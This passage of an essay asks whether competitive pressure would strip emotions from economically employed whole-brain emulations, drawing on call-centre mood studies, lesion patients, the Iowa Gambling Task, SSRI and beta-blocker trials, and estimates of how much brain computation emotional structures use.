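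Workers answered fewer calls when they were in a better mood. One extra point on the five-point mood scale reduced the number by 0.9 to 1.3 calls an hour, or roughly 13 to 19% of the average of 7.1, depending on whether the researchers used rain, sport or both. Happier workers spent more time off the phone and unavailable. Their calls were no shorter or longer, and their customers were no more satisfied. The statistical evidence is not very strong, since only the estimate using both rain and sport is significant at the usual 5% level.

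The studies probably disagree partly because they measure performance differently. A BT worker who spends longer charming a customer into renewing a contract does well by Bellet's measure. Someone who handles complaints and returns has fewer chances to bring in revenue by being charming, and her employer may just want her to move on to the next call. *Waking Up on the Wrong Side of the Desk*, from Knowledge at Wharton, reports a third study, in which the management researchers Rothbard and Wilk found that both good and bad moods affected the productivity of call-centre staff at an insurance company, and that good moods had the larger effect. Yet Coviello and colleagues note that the same study found no significant link between mood and the number of calls per hour.

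Coviello and colleagues consider pay more important. BT's sales staff could earn a bonus, while most of the American workers had a fixed wage. In the American data, good moods reduced the number of calls among people who earned less than 20% of their pay through performance. They had no clear effect on those who earned 20 to 60% that way, and seemed to increase calls among the few who earned over 80%.

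The researchers suggest that people on a fixed wage work partly out of fear of losing their jobs, and that a good mood makes losing them seem less likely. In support of this, they found that happier workers answered fewer calls only if they had been in the job for less than about 13 months, and so presumably felt less secure. They could not rule out the simpler explanation that cheerful people on a fixed wage spend more time chatting.

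If the fear explanation is right, it somewhat supports Caplan's view that fear motivates workers, since a slight increase in worry seems to have kept people at their desks. Coviello and colleagues advise against making workers miserable, partly because they would leave for another firm, but an emulation can't leave if her owner controls her hardware. However, the workers in this study feared losing an ordinary job, which is much less frightening than torture or deletion, and slight worry may make people work harder even if terror does not.

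Whether emulations would resemble the American workers or the British ones depends on how they are paid. An emulation on a subsistence wage gets no bonus. But if her output this year determines whether there will be ten copies of her next year or ten thousand, and she cares about that, she has a far larger incentive than anyone at BT.

Both studies also rely on very small changes in mood, so neither shows how strong emotion affects work. In the American study, rain lowered the average mood by only 0.037 points out of five and raised the number of calls by 0.049 an hour. That works out to about 1.3 more calls an hour for a full-point drop in mood, but only if a change 27 times larger than the one the rain produced would have 27 times the effect. The two teams also disagree about how weather affects mood. Coviello and colleagues found that rainy-day moods had an effect even in call centres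 without windows, and think that the weather affects people on their way to work. At BT, the weather seemed to matter only if workers could see it from their desks.

### Excitement, gloom and the type of work

Arousal is psychologists' term for how activated someone is, from drowsy to frantic. It is closer than happiness to the intensity of a feeling. An often-repeated idea, which goes back to experiments on mice in 1908, is that performance rises with arousal up to a point and then falls, and that the fall begins at a lower level of arousal when the task is hard. Psychologists disagree about how generally this holds. If it holds for programming, an employer would want programmers to be fairly alert and interested, but would not benefit from the kind of excitement that keeps a mathematician awake all night.

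A feeling can help the people who have it even if it has little or no correlation with performance across a whole group. Some athletes compete best when they are so nervous that they feel ill, while others need to be calm, and sport psychologists often try to find the right level for each person. Suppose that half of all sprinters run fastest when very anxious and half when relaxed, and that every sprinter has learned to get into her best state before a race. Anxiety and speed would then have no correlation across all sprinters. A recruiter choosing originals for speed would end up with the same mix of nervous and relaxed people as before, but adjusting the nervous ones to be calm would make them slower.

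Bad moods may be useful in some jobs too. Some experiments have found that mildly sad people examine evidence more carefully and are harder to mislead. Coviello and colleagues cite research in which a bad mood made people think unrelated dangers were more common. Overestimating danger would make someone a poor salesman but perhaps a good bridge inspector, at least if inspectors are more often too confident than too cautious. An employer with saved copies might start sales staff from copies made in a good mood and inspectors from copies made in a slightly gloomy one.

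Laboratory research on creative work has often suggested the opposite. Bellet and colleagues list experiments in which people in a good mood thought more flexibly and came up with more creative answers. They expect this to help in jobs that require new solutions and to matter less in jobs that require following precise instructions, and they say happiness could even be a distraction in some jobs. Their own results partly fit this. Happier workers did much better at selling bundles of products and persuading customers to renew, but hardly any better at taking routine orders.

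The division into creative and routine work doesn't explain everything, since adding up numbers is very routine and Oswald's happier subjects did more of it. They may have tried harder because they were paid for each answer. Good moods don't seem to improve executive functions, the abilities that people use to hold information in mind, resist distraction and switch between tasks. *The effects of happiness and hope on executive functions* (2025) cites an earlier meta-analysis of 19 effect sizes, which found that positive emotions had no effect on these abilities.

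These differences matter because Hanson expects the first large markets for emulations to be in fields such as software and law, which include both creative and routine tasks. In law, negotiating a settlement is something like persuading an angry customer to stay, as BT's sales staff do, while checking 400 leases for a missing clause is more like taking orders. If an employer can use separate copies for the two jobs, he may have a reason to keep the negotiator cheerful but no particular reason to care how the lease checker feels.

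### Choosing one worker in a million

A correlation of 0.3 looks unimpressive in an ordinary office, where the happy and unhappy workers overlap almost completely. It matters much more if employers choose only a tiny fraction of people. On the bell-curve assumption in the previous section, the people chosen differ from the average in feeling by *r* times as much as they do in productivity, counting both in standard deviations. One can work out their average productivity from

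$$\bar z = \frac{\varphi(c)}{p}$$

where *p* is the fraction of people chosen, *c* is the lowest productivity that gets someone chosen, and *φ*(*c*) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. For one person in a million, *c* is about 4.75 and the average is about 4.95. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 1.5 standard deviations of feeling, and multiplying by 0.1 gives 0.5.

The table shows what this would mean for several correlations. The two estimates for job satisfaction are 0.17 and 0.30, and Salgado and Moscoso's estimate for felt well-being is 0.37. The value 0.10 is a more pessimistic guess.

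| Correlation | Average feeling of those chosen (standard deviations) | Share of the population below that average | Chosen people who feel less than the average person | Chosen people more than 2 standard deviations above average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 7% |
| 0.17 | 0.8 | 80% | 20% | 12% |
| 0.30 | 1.5 | 93% | 6% | 29% |
| 0.37 | 1.8 | 97% | 2% | 43% |

Only about 2% of the general population is more than two standard deviations above average. Even at a correlation of 0.17, this group would be about five times as common among the people chosen. This is the best support from research on ordinary workers for the claim that emulations would have unusually strong or pleasant feelings.

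But the correlations in the table are for satisfaction and pleasant feelings. The calculation applies to intensity of feeling only if intensity has a similar correlation with performance. The sprinters show how that correlation could be close to zero even when intensity matters to every individual. If it were zero, the people chosen would feel about as strongly as anyone else, however productive they were.

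The straight-line assumption could also fail, though it may be reasonable within the ordinary range. In the 2020 version of the BT study, Bellet and colleagues found that sales rose fairly steadily from workers' unhappiest weeks to their happiest, with a difference of about 13% between the two. But the study compared each worker's weeks with one another, and few of the workers were very happy. A correlation between people could arise mostly because miserable workers do badly, even if delighted workers do no better than contented ones.

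Suppose this is so, and performance falls steadily as feeling drops below average but doesn't change above it. With enough random variation, the overall correlation can still be 0.3, so a researcher who reported only the correlation would not notice the difference. But choosing the top one in a million would then raise the average feeling by only about 0.6 standard deviations instead of 1.5. Even the most extreme selection couldn't raise it beyond about 0.8, because selecting for performance wouldn't distinguish between people with above-average feeling. Employers would avoid unhappy originals but choose among the rest without regard to how strongly they felt.

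The link between feelings and performance could also be stronger among the very best workers. Perhaps becoming one of the world's best mathematicians takes twenty years of practice, and only people with an unusual love of the subject practise for that long. A study of ordinary office workers would miss this, because most of them have never needed so much persistence. Existing samples are too small to tell. A random group of 54,417 workers, as many as in the largest meta-analysis of job satisfaction mentioned above, would have only about a 5% chance of including a one-in-a-million worker.

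A smaller problem is that the formula's estimate of 0.30 applies to perfect measurement, while real recruiters choose people by their records, interviews and reputations, which are imperfect guides to productivity. The more their choices depend on luck and reputation, the less feeling they would select along with talent. After the first scans, employers could measure productivity more accurately by giving the same work to copies of many different people and counting the results.

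Even a reliable correlation between strong feelings and performance among the very best workers wouldn't show whether a brilliant engineer needs her enthusiasm. The mood experiments come closest to testing this, but they study only small changes, such as a little added amusement or a little less cheerfulness because of the weather. They don't remove someone's interest in her work and measure what she produces over the next year. The closest human cases to that are people with emotions blunted by illness or drugs.

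## What do emotions contribute to thinking and effort?

Brain damage and drugs seldom remove all of a person's emotions. More often they disrupt one function of emotion, such as getting a person to start a task, and leave the others mostly intact, so it helps to consider each function separately. An employer of emulations would lose output by removing a feeling only if nothing else could serve the same function.

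### Interrupting the task in hand

People can attend to only a few things at once. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, argued that a mind with this limit can still pursue many goals by putting them in a queue, as long as none is urgent. He thought that emotion lets an urgent need move ahead of the others.

In Simon's theory, a noticing process runs constantly in the background. It picks up sudden or unexpected events, bodily needs such as hunger, and memories that arouse anxiety. If one of these is urgent enough, the process interrupts what the person is doing and starts a different program, though she may return to the first one later. Bodily arousal follows, and Simon assumed that the feeling comes last, when the person senses that arousal. He largely left the feeling out of his theory.

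An emulated lawyer needs this mechanism when she is drafting a lease and remembers that an appeal is due at five o'clock. She has less use for the parts that respond to physical danger and hunger, because nothing in a virtual office will fall on her and her employer can keep her from getting hungry. Simon also thought that social situations are so emotional because other people are the most unpredictable part of our surroundings. If the lawyer's colleagues were all copies of her, she would presumably find them easier to predict.

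Simon expected practice to make people less emotional. Someone learning to ride a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while a skilled cyclist can talk while riding. This fits Hanson's expectation that emulations with decades of experience would be calm. But on Simon's account, they would be calm because their work had become familiar, and they would still need emotion to interrupt them when something unfamiliar went wrong.

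An emotion can also interrupt a person too often. Simon pointed out that an intense, persistent stimulus can keep interrupting a person's response to it, so that she never responds in an organised way. This might happen to the programmer who fears deletion. Fear gets her to start looking for the fault, but if the thought of being deleted interrupts her every few minutes, she will take longer to find it.

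Marvin Minsky, another pioneer of artificial intelligence, thought that an emotion changes how a person thinks as well as what she does. In *Falling in Love*, from a draft of his book *The Emotion Machine*, he describes the mind as a large collection of "resources", and an emotional state as what results when some are turned on and others off. Anger turns on resources that make a person faster and more forceful, and turns off some that make her careful. On this view, an employer couldn't remove anger by deleting one piece of the brain, because the same resources also serve other states. But he might only need to disable the switch that selects them, which could be much easier. Minsky admitted that the idea was vague, and we can't tell from it how small the switches are.

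### Marking options as good or bad

The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed that emotion also helps people choose. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) describe his theory and criticise it at length in *The somatic marker hypothesis*. According to the theory, when a person considers an option, her brain either recreates some of the bodily state that went with similar choices in the past or represents that state without changing the body. This marks the option as good or bad. She drops options marked as bad and reasons carefully only about the rest. She may notice the mark as a gut feeling, but Damasio thinks it can also work without her awareness.

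The theory came from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. One patient, known as EVR, lost this area on both sides of his brain after a tumour. He did as well as other people, or better, on tests of intellect, including memory and attention. But he could no longer plan ahead, and he chose unsuitable friends and business partners. The neuroscientist Antoine Bechara, who worked with Damasio, writes that such patients have trouble even planning their workday. If an adjustment impaired an emulated lawyer in a similar way, an employer who tested her on one clause at a time might sell thousands of copies before anyone noticed the impairment.

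Damasio's group devised the Iowa Gambling Task to reproduce this problem in the laboratory. A player starts with a loan of 2,000 dollars in play money and draws 100 cards from four decks. Every card from two of the decks wins 100 dollars, and every card from the other two wins 50, but some cards also carry a penalty. For every ten cards, the average results are

$$10 \times 100 - 1250 = -250 \quad\text{and}\quad 10 \times 50 - 250 = +250$$

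A player who drew only from the decks that looked more generous would therefore lose $2,500 over the whole game, while one who drew only from the others would win $2,500.

In the first study, 44 healthy people gradually moved to the good decks, while six patients kept preferring the bad ones. A second study measured how much players sweated, a sign of bodily arousal. Healthy players began to sweat more just before drawing from a bad deck, but seven patients did not, although they still reacted after winning or losing. *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997) reported that healthy players start to avoid the bad decks before they can say what is wrong with those decks.

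Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, doubted this because the 1997 researchers had asked players only general questions, such as what they knew about the game. They asked 20 students more specific questions, including how they rated each deck and how much they thought it paid. Students who were choosing well could nearly always say which decks were better, and usually gave figures that justified the choice. The students knew the right strategy more reliably than they followed it. Maia and McClelland concluded that the game gives no reason to believe in unconscious markers. Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that the critics had tested no patients and had not measured anyone's skin conductance.

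Another possible explanation for the patients' results is that they have trouble giving up a preference they have already formed. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* notes that the large losses in one of the bad decks come fairly late, so the deck looks good at first. To do well, a player has to give up her early preference for it, and patients with this kind of damage are often poor at that in other tasks too.

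In the 1997 study, three of the six patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them, so their problem was not a lack of information. The dispute has not overturned this result, which may be the most relevant one for emulations. But three people is a very small sample, and they might have lacked something other than emotion, such as the ability to drop a habit. Dunn and colleagues concluded that Damasio's theory needs more support. The evidence that this part of the brain matters for running one's life is much better than the evidence that it works through bodily feelings.

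### Getting started and keeping going

*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff et al., 2013) describes a 41-year-old man, KD, who had strokes on both sides of his basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help turn motives into actions. KD had been outgoing. After the strokes, he lost his job and couldn't bring himself to claim unemployment benefit. He had loved music, but when he moved to a new flat he never set up his stereo. He spent most of the day waiting for his flatmates to come home and cook. His IQ and movement were normal, and he was not depressed.

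The researchers measured his drive with a game in which he watched a traffic light on a screen and had to move his eyes to a target when it turned green. The reward in pence fell quickly with the delay *t*, in milliseconds:

$$R = 150\,e^{-t/100}$$

Someone who waits for the green light takes roughly 250 milliseconds to respond and earns about 12 pence. Guessing when it will change might cut the response time to 60 milliseconds and raise the earnings to about 82 pence, but guessing too early costs 10 pence. Healthy people made 42% of their movements early enough to have been guesses, compared with 8% for KD.

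An hour after a single dose of levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, he began to guess more, and by the end of the session he guessed 43% of the time. After several months, his doctors took him off levodopa, and his earnings fell back to about 14 pence a trial. They then gave him ropinirole, which acts directly on dopamine receptors, and he earned 27 pence a trial, as much as the best of the healthy volunteers. He also talked more readily, took more interest in what was going on around him, and got a job.

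KD is only one patient, and his caution in the game might have come from a dislike of risk. But the researchers also gave him a task with no penalties, in which healthy people looked slightly faster towards the rewarded side. KD looked equally fast towards both sides until he took levodopa. Similarly, in experiments, rats with disrupted dopamine in one part of the brain switch to food that takes less effort to get.

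KD is perhaps the closest human case to the imaginary programmer who feels nothing and runs another test when one fails. But KD had lost much of his interest in how things turned out, and he didn't persist as the programmer does. If an employer weakened the same circuits to remove an emulation's enthusiasm, the result might be a calm, intelligent worker who did nothing unless told to.

Raising dopamine above normal with a single dose of levodopa did not increase effort in twelve healthy people. They took the same amount as KD and earned 23 pence a trial, compared with 24 on a placebo. These results are a reason not to remove ordinary motivation, but they don't support the idea that unusually strong motivation brings further benefits.

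Drive can also fail while other emotions survive. KD's damage matches a kind of apathy that *Histamine and motivation* describes as a loss of spontaneity, in which a person needs outside prompting to start acting. According to *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease*, this kind may leave a person's emotional response to a situation intact while weakening the connection between a reward and the action that would earn it. If the reverse is also possible, an employer might be able to remove some other emotions and keep the drive.

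### Learning from what went well or badly

Pleasure and disappointment may also teach people what to do next time. Psychologists often describe this kind of learning with a simple model. A person expects an option to be worth *V*, tries it, and gets a result *R*. She then moves her expectation part of the way towards the result:

$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha\,(R - V)$$

The difference *R* − *V* measures how much better or worse things went than she expected, and *α* is how fast she learns. When she next chooses between options A and B, the chance that she picks A is

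$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (V_A - V_B)}}$$

where *β* is her reinforcement sensitivity, or how much her expectations affect her choice. If A seems better by 0.5, a person with a *β* of 6 picks it about 95% of the time, and a person with a *β* of 3 about 82% of the time. Both believe that A is better, but the second person acts on the belief less reliably.

Antidepressants seem to affect this process. Many patients who take SSRIs, which increase the effect of the neuromodulator serotonin, say that their emotions, both good and bad, become duller. *Optimizing the diagnosis and treatment of depression in primary care* gives the share as 40 to 60% for SSRIs and a related group of drugs, though it recommends a competing drug, and depression itself can dull emotions.

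Trials on healthy people avoid the second problem. In *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity* (2023), Langley, Armand and colleagues gave 32 volunteers an SSRI for at least three weeks and 34 others a placebo. In a game where the better option changed partway through, the drug lowered *β* but did not clearly change *α*. In a second game, volunteers on the drug were less likely to repeat a choice that had just won. The difference appeared mainly when the win followed an unusual event in the game. After those wins, 81% of the volunteers on the drug repeated their choice, compared with 88% on the placebo. The researchers suggest that this may be what patients experience as blunting.

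Other trials found related effects. McCabe, Mishor and colleagues (2010), in *Diminished Neural Processing of Aversive and Rewarding Stimuli*, reported that a week on a similar drug reduced healthy people's brain responses to the sight and taste of chocolate. *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram*, a trial with 64 volunteers, found that those taking escitalopram learned less from punishment.

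The results of Langley and colleagues are fairly encouraging for an employer who wants to calm his workers. The drug had no significant effect on memory, attention or self-control, and people taking it did not make significantly more mistakes, even in the game where their *β* fell. An emulation who already knew her job could probably manage with less sensitivity to reward. The emulation who trains for the job needs it more, and a small loss in what she learns would pass to every copy. The trials don't show how large that loss would be, because nobody in them had to learn a profession over several years.

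### Making promises and threats believable

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can help people by making them act against their interests. Suppose that clients of an emulated contractor can cheat her out of 200 dollars, and that taking one to court costs her 300. If she only weighs costs and benefits, she will never sue, and clients who know this might cheat her on one contract in ten, which costs her an average of 20 dollars a contract. If they know that she gets angry enough to sue anyway, they might cheat her on only one contract in a hundred. She gets her 200 dollars back each time but pays 300 for the lawsuit, which costs her an average of 3 dollars a contract.

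Anger changes what a person wants to do when someone has wronged her, and guilt does the same when she has a chance to cheat someone else. She benefits because other people expect these reactions and treat her better beforehand. This works only if they can recognise her temper or her honesty, and Frank thought that they often can because blushes and expressions are hard to fake.

Emulations would have other ways to convince people that they would retaliate. A client could ask to see what a hundred copies of the contractor did when someone cheated them. If a million copies share a reputation, it may be worth spending 300 dollars to show that nobody gets away with cheating any of them, and she can work that out without getting angry. Anger is useful to Frank's contractor because she is only one person and strangers can't test how she would react, but neither would be true of an emulation with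 many copies.

An emulated worker's employer may not want her to keep all her emotions. If bad treatment makes her angry enough to refuse work, she gains bargaining power over him. He has more reason to keep her guilt about breaking promises, at least until he has another way to check her honesty.

### Steadier hands

Less emotion sometimes helps. Musicians with stage fright often take beta-blockers, which block some of adrenaline's effects on the body. *Stage fright in musicians* (Neftel and colleagues, 1982) tested a beta-blocker against a placebo in 22 string players. With the placebo, the players' fast repeated movements were about 26% more uneven in front of an audience than without one, while with the beta-blocker the audience made no significant difference. *Effect of Oxprenolol on Stage-Fright in Musicians* (James, Griffith and colleagues, 1977), an earlier trial with 24 musicians,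 found that professional assessors preferred the performances on a beta-blocker and that the most nervous players improved the most.

These trials are old and small, but musicians seem to agree with their results. *Beta-blockers in Musicians* (Chmiela, Lachowska et al., 2026) describes a survey in which 27% of 2,212 American orchestral musicians had used the drugs, and a 2024 survey in which 57% of 311 musicians reported using them at auditions. Sports authorities ban beta-blockers in archery and shooting, where a steady hand is an advantage.

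The drugs mostly reduce the physical symptoms of fear. Neftel's players were just as afraid before going on stage, though they remembered less fear during the concert. *Musical Performance and Biomedical Human Enhancement* also explains that propranolol, the most common beta-blocker, stops shaking and a racing heart but not fear or negative thoughts. So these trials don't show that a fearless violinist would play better, and she might practise less. Kinney, Saville and colleagues (2025) note in *Therapeutic Interventions for Music Performance Anxiety* that performance anxiety sometimes does little harm and may even improve a performance.

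Designers of emulations could suppress the body's reactions more than beta-blockers do, though sometimes with drawbacks. An emulation's hands shake only if the software simulates the shaking. A designer could leave it out for a lawyer, whose work doesn't depend on hands, but would have to be more careful with a violinist, because vibrato is a controlled tremor. Chmiela and colleagues mention one violinist whose daily beta-blocker damaged their vibrato. If Damasio is right, weakening the body's reactions might also make decisions worse. But in his theory the brain can represent those reactions without the body, and Dunn and colleagues found little evidence that signals from the body cause people to choose well in the gambling task.

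### Does any of this need a feeling?

One can describe each of these jobs without mentioning feelings. Simon gave the example of EPAM, a program that memorised syllables and could break off to deal with a new one when it appeared, presumably without feeling startled. A few lines of code can carry out the learning equations above, and Damasio's markers are supposed to work even when people are unaware of them. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist who distinguishes "wanting" from "liking", found with his colleagues that rats without nearly all their dopamine would starve unless someone fed them, yet still made the facial movements that rats make when they taste something sweet. The rats seemed to still feel pleasure but lack the drive to pursue it. Pleasure may therefore not be enough to produce effort, and perhaps effort can also occur without pleasure.

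The best reply is that these examples are too simple. Somebody defined in advance what counts as an interruption for EPAM. An emulated lawyer has to compare an approaching deadline, a colleague's hurt expression and a faint suspicion that two figures don't add up, and nobody has given her a scale for doing so. How good or bad each one feels provides that scale. A feeling also keeps bothering her until she does something about it, whereas she can know a fact and ignore it, as some of Damasio's patients did when they knew which decks were bad. A signal that did all this for any problem would be so similar to a feeling that it might be one.

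The patients' cases can't decide between the two arguments, because the patients may have lost a feeling or only a signal that usually comes with one. The first argument seems stronger as a claim about what is possible. Nobody has shown that a mind must feel something to weigh a deadline against a hurt colleague, and an engineer designing a mind from scratch might find another way to do it.

The second argument is a better guide to what would happen to a human brain, even if it is wrong in theory. The signals and the feelings seem to depend on many of the same brain mechanisms. When KD took ropinirole, his eye movements became faster and he regained interest in other people. An employer limited to drug-like adjustments would often have to accept the feeling along with the signal, whether or not the feeling does anything.

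### The hardest and easiest emotions to remove

Interest in getting things done looks like the hardest emotion to remove from a human brain without reducing output. Nearly every job needs it, and KD's case shows that intelligence doesn't make up for lacking it. The sense that one outcome is better than another seems almost as hard to remove, including the mild disappointment that makes a person try something else next time. An employer would probably also want to keep some uneasiness about things that may have gone wrong, since a lawyer who worries about an appeal is less likely to forget it. None of these has to be intense. KD needed to regain only an ordinary level of motivation, and the lawyer needs only enough worry to make her check the date.

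Anger and guilt are more necessary in some jobs than in others. A negotiator may need both to help her clients predict what she will do, until they have a better way to predict it. Someone who checks leases alone may need neither.

The shaking and racing heart of stage fright are the easiest to remove, followed by hunger and the fear of physical danger where neither serves a purpose. Removing lasting terror might also lose little, since on Simon's account it keeps interrupting the work it is supposed to motivate. But the removal would have to be precise, because reducing fear by making every outcome matter less could also take away the lawyer's reason to finish the lease.

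## How much computation would be saved by removing emotions?

Even a useful emotion could disappear if something that needed less computation did the same job. This is the main reason to doubt that strong feelings would last among emulations, and it applies whether or not employers dislike those feelings.

Suppose that an emulated insurance assessor costs 100 dollars a day to run and earns a subsistence wage of 100 dollars a day. Researchers then find a change to her mind that lets her do the same work with 10% less processing, as in the earlier example from Overcoming Bias. A changed copy costs 90 dollars a day to run, so it can work for 95 dollars a day even after paying the researchers 5% of its wages. At that wage the unchanged assessor loses 5 dollars a day, and when her savings run out she can no longer pay for her hardware. The hardware's owner can load the changed version onto it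 the same day.

If emulations' hardware cost a trillion dollars a year, a change that saved 10% would be worth $100 billion a year, enough to repay a vast research effort, and one that saved 0.1% would still be worth $1 billion. So even feelings that use little computation could be removed. Researchers would keep looking for savings until the only feelings left were those worth more than the computation they used. The rest of a worker's motivation would come from dispositions that need little computation, such as a tendency to persist or to check figures twice.

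A participant in the *Superintelligence 18* reading group made a similar argument about attention. If emulations let pleasant surroundings distract them, they would lose out to emulations who were "completely indifferent" to comfort and gave all their mental capacity to the job. Another participant replied that the surroundings could still be luxurious as long as they weren't too distracting. This reply seems right about a nice view from the office window, but it is less reassuring about grief or infatuation, which a worker can't ignore.

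The roboticist Hans Moravec made a more general version of this argument decades earlier, in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992). He expects competitors to succeed by making ever more refined use of the matter and space they already have. He thinks a human mind would do badly in such a world because it would have to simulate a body, while artificial intelligences would not. He estimates that storing a brain would take less than 10¹⁵ bits, and that storing a body and its surroundings, which the mind needs to stay sane, would take perhaps a thousand times more.

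Moravec's argument is about bodies, but it could also apply to anything a mind needs only because it used to be human. However, the winners he describes are machines that never had a body to simulate. An employer who starts with a human brain has to remove its emotions, which may not be possible without damaging something else.

### Processing, working time and bad decisions

An emotion can cost an employer money in several ways. Simulating the cells that produce it takes processing. It can also take up working time. A programmer who broods for forty minutes over a colleague's remark uses hardware all that time and produces nothing. And it can lead to bad decisions, as when she is too proud to ask the same colleague for help with a fault that the colleague could fix in five minutes. In *Would human uploads have emotions?*, a post to a futurist mailing list, BillK (2024) expects uploaded people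 to be glad to be rid of the trouble their emotions cause them.

An employer can reduce brooding and pride by choosing a calmer original or adjusting the one he has, but neither would necessarily save any processing. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that most brain simulations update every neuron and synapse at fixed intervals, typically every 0.1 milliseconds, whether or not they are active. Simulating a furious brain this way takes as much computation as simulating a calm one. To save processing, someone would have to delete the cells or replace them with something simpler.

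The exception is event-driven simulation, in which the computer does most of its calculations only when a neuron fires. Zanichelli and colleagues think that this could cut the computation by a couple of orders of magnitude, though the advantage shrinks in dense networks that fire a lot. A less active brain would then take less computation to simulate. But a calm brain isn't necessarily less active, because many neurons work by inhibiting others, so keeping one's temper might take more activity than losing it.

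### How much of the brain produces emotion?

The usual figure for the number of neurons in a human brain is 86 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that this figure comes from the brains of four men, and that a later study of five women using the same method found an average of only 67 billion. He thinks the data support only a range of 61 to 99 billion. This uncertainty hardly matters here because the structures best known for their role in emotion are so small.

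The amygdala, which helps a person react to threats and other important events, is one of them. García-Amado and Prensa (2012), in *Stereological Analysis of Neuron, Glial and Endothelial Cell Numbers*, counted cells in samples from seven people and found an average of 15.3 million neurons on one side of the brain, or about 31 million per person. *Stereological study of the neuronal number and volume of 38 brain subdivisions* cites a count of 12.2 million per side from an earlier sample of ten people.

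The hypothalamus controls hormones and bodily drives such as hunger. *Deep brain stimulation of the hypothalamic region* gives its volume as 4 cubic centimetres, or 0.3% of the brain. If its neurons are packed as densely as those of the amygdala, it has about 64 million. The dopamine neurons of the substantia nigra, which are important for both motivation and movement, number about 382,000 according to *Living on the edge with too many mouths to feed*.

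| Structure | Neurons | Share of 86 billion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Amygdala, both sides | 31 million | 0.04% |
| Hypothalamus | 64 million | 0.07% |
| Dopamine neurons of the substantia nigra | 0.4 million | 0.0004% |
| Total | 95 million | 0.11% |

So these structures contain about 0.11% of the brain's neurons. The figure for the hypothalamus is the least certain. *A high-resolution in vivo magnetic resonance imaging atlas* measured its volume as only 0.83 cubic centimetres, which would reduce its neurons to about 13 million. The larger estimate of its volume would give it 0.3% of the brain's neurons, or about 260 million. The total is 0.04% using all the lowest figures and 0.35% using all the highest.

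Synapses are a better measure of computation than neurons, because they are far more numerous and Sandberg and Bostrom expect the computational load to depend mostly on them. Each of the 382,000 dopamine neurons in the human substantia nigra may have between 1 and 2.4 million synapses, while an average neuron has a few thousand. If that average is between 3,000 and 6,000, these dopamine neurons have roughly 0.07 to 0.36% of the brain's synapses, hundreds of times their share of its neurons. The ventral tegmental area, a neighbouring group of dopamine cells, would probably add little. According to *Evidence That Substantia Nigra Pars Compacta Dopaminergic Neurons Are Selectively Vulnerable*, each dopamine neuron there makes only about a tenth as many connections as one in the substantia nigra, at least in rats.

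Removing all these structures might save about half a percent of the processing, judging by synapse counts. It would also be a serious mistake, because the same dopamine cells help people move and start tasks.

The bigger problem with the estimate is that it leaves out emotional processing outside these structures. *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain* describes close connections between the amygdala and the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and suggests that enforcing social rules through emotion may draw on the parts of the cortex used for planning and control. *The uniqueness of the human brain* puts 16 billion neurons, or 19% of the total, in the cortex. If a quarter of them took part in emotion, those 4 billion alone would be nearly 5% of the brain's neurons.

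The share of synapses would be larger still, because most neurons outside the cortex are tiny cells in the cerebellum with only a few inputs. If the cortex had 80% of the brain's synapses, a quarter of it would account for 20% of the processing. This is 40 times the estimate of half a percent, and the only difference is how much of the cortex one counts as emotional.

Even if emotion uses 20% of the brain, an employer saves only what he can remove without losing something else he wants. The patient EVR, described in the previous section, lost part of his frontal cortex and could no longer organise his life. An area that helps a lawyer feel uneasy about a contract may also help her remember why. Nobody knows how many cortical neurons only produce feelings, and the number could be close to zero.

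Emotion could also require computation that counting cells would miss. If mood depends on chemistry that a purely electrical model leaves out, the builders might have to simulate the whole brain in more detail. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a detailed electrical model would take about 10²² operations per second, and that one which also tracked a hundred chemicals in each small compartment of each cell would take about 10²⁵. In that case, the chemistry would account for 99.9% of the computation. Zanichelli and colleagues leave neuromodulation out of their estimates, so those can't be used to work out how much it would add.

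This is probably the best argument that feelings could take a lot of computation, but it's a weaker case for an emotionless worker than it seems. Learning depends on the same chemicals, so an employer would need to simulate at least a simplified version of their effects, and a version good enough to preserve learning might well preserve mood too.

### When would removing a feeling pay?

Suppose that an emulation costs *C* to run and produces output worth *Y*. Removing a feeling saves a share *s* of the cost but loses a share *q* of the output. The cost of each unit of output changes from *C*/*Y* to

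$$\frac{(1-s)\,C}{(1-q)\,Y}$$

which is lower than before only if *q* is smaller than *s*. An emulation without the feeling would displace the original if it lost 2% of its output and saved 3% of its cost, but not if the numbers were the other way round.

If an employer deleted the structures in the table from an emulated lawyer, it would save half a percent of her processing, which is worth less than four minutes in a 12-hour working day. If she then forgot deadlines or had to be told to start each task, and her output fell by 2%, each contract would cost about 1.5% more than before, and a competitor who had left her unmodified would outcompete her employer.

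An insurance assessor who is unhappily in love might spend 30 minutes of every 12-hour shift thinking about it. If a small adjustment stopped this, she could do the same work in 11.5 hours, saving 4.2% of her running cost. If the adjustment also made her less sympathetic to claimants, and the firm lost 1% of her output to the resulting complaints, each claim would still cost about 3.2% less to assess, so selection would favor the adjusted version. The saving comes entirely from working time, without deleting any cells, and is about eight times as large as the lawyer's saving in processing.

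Bad decisions affect the output side of the rule. If pride lowers a programmer's output by 3% but raises it by 1% by making her check her work, removing it makes *q* equal to −2%. The employer then gains even if he saves no processing or time. But if a feeling improves her decisions overall, the savings must be large enough to make up for losing it. The processing saved is probably well under 1%, so the outcome depends much more on how a feeling affects the work than on how much computation it takes.

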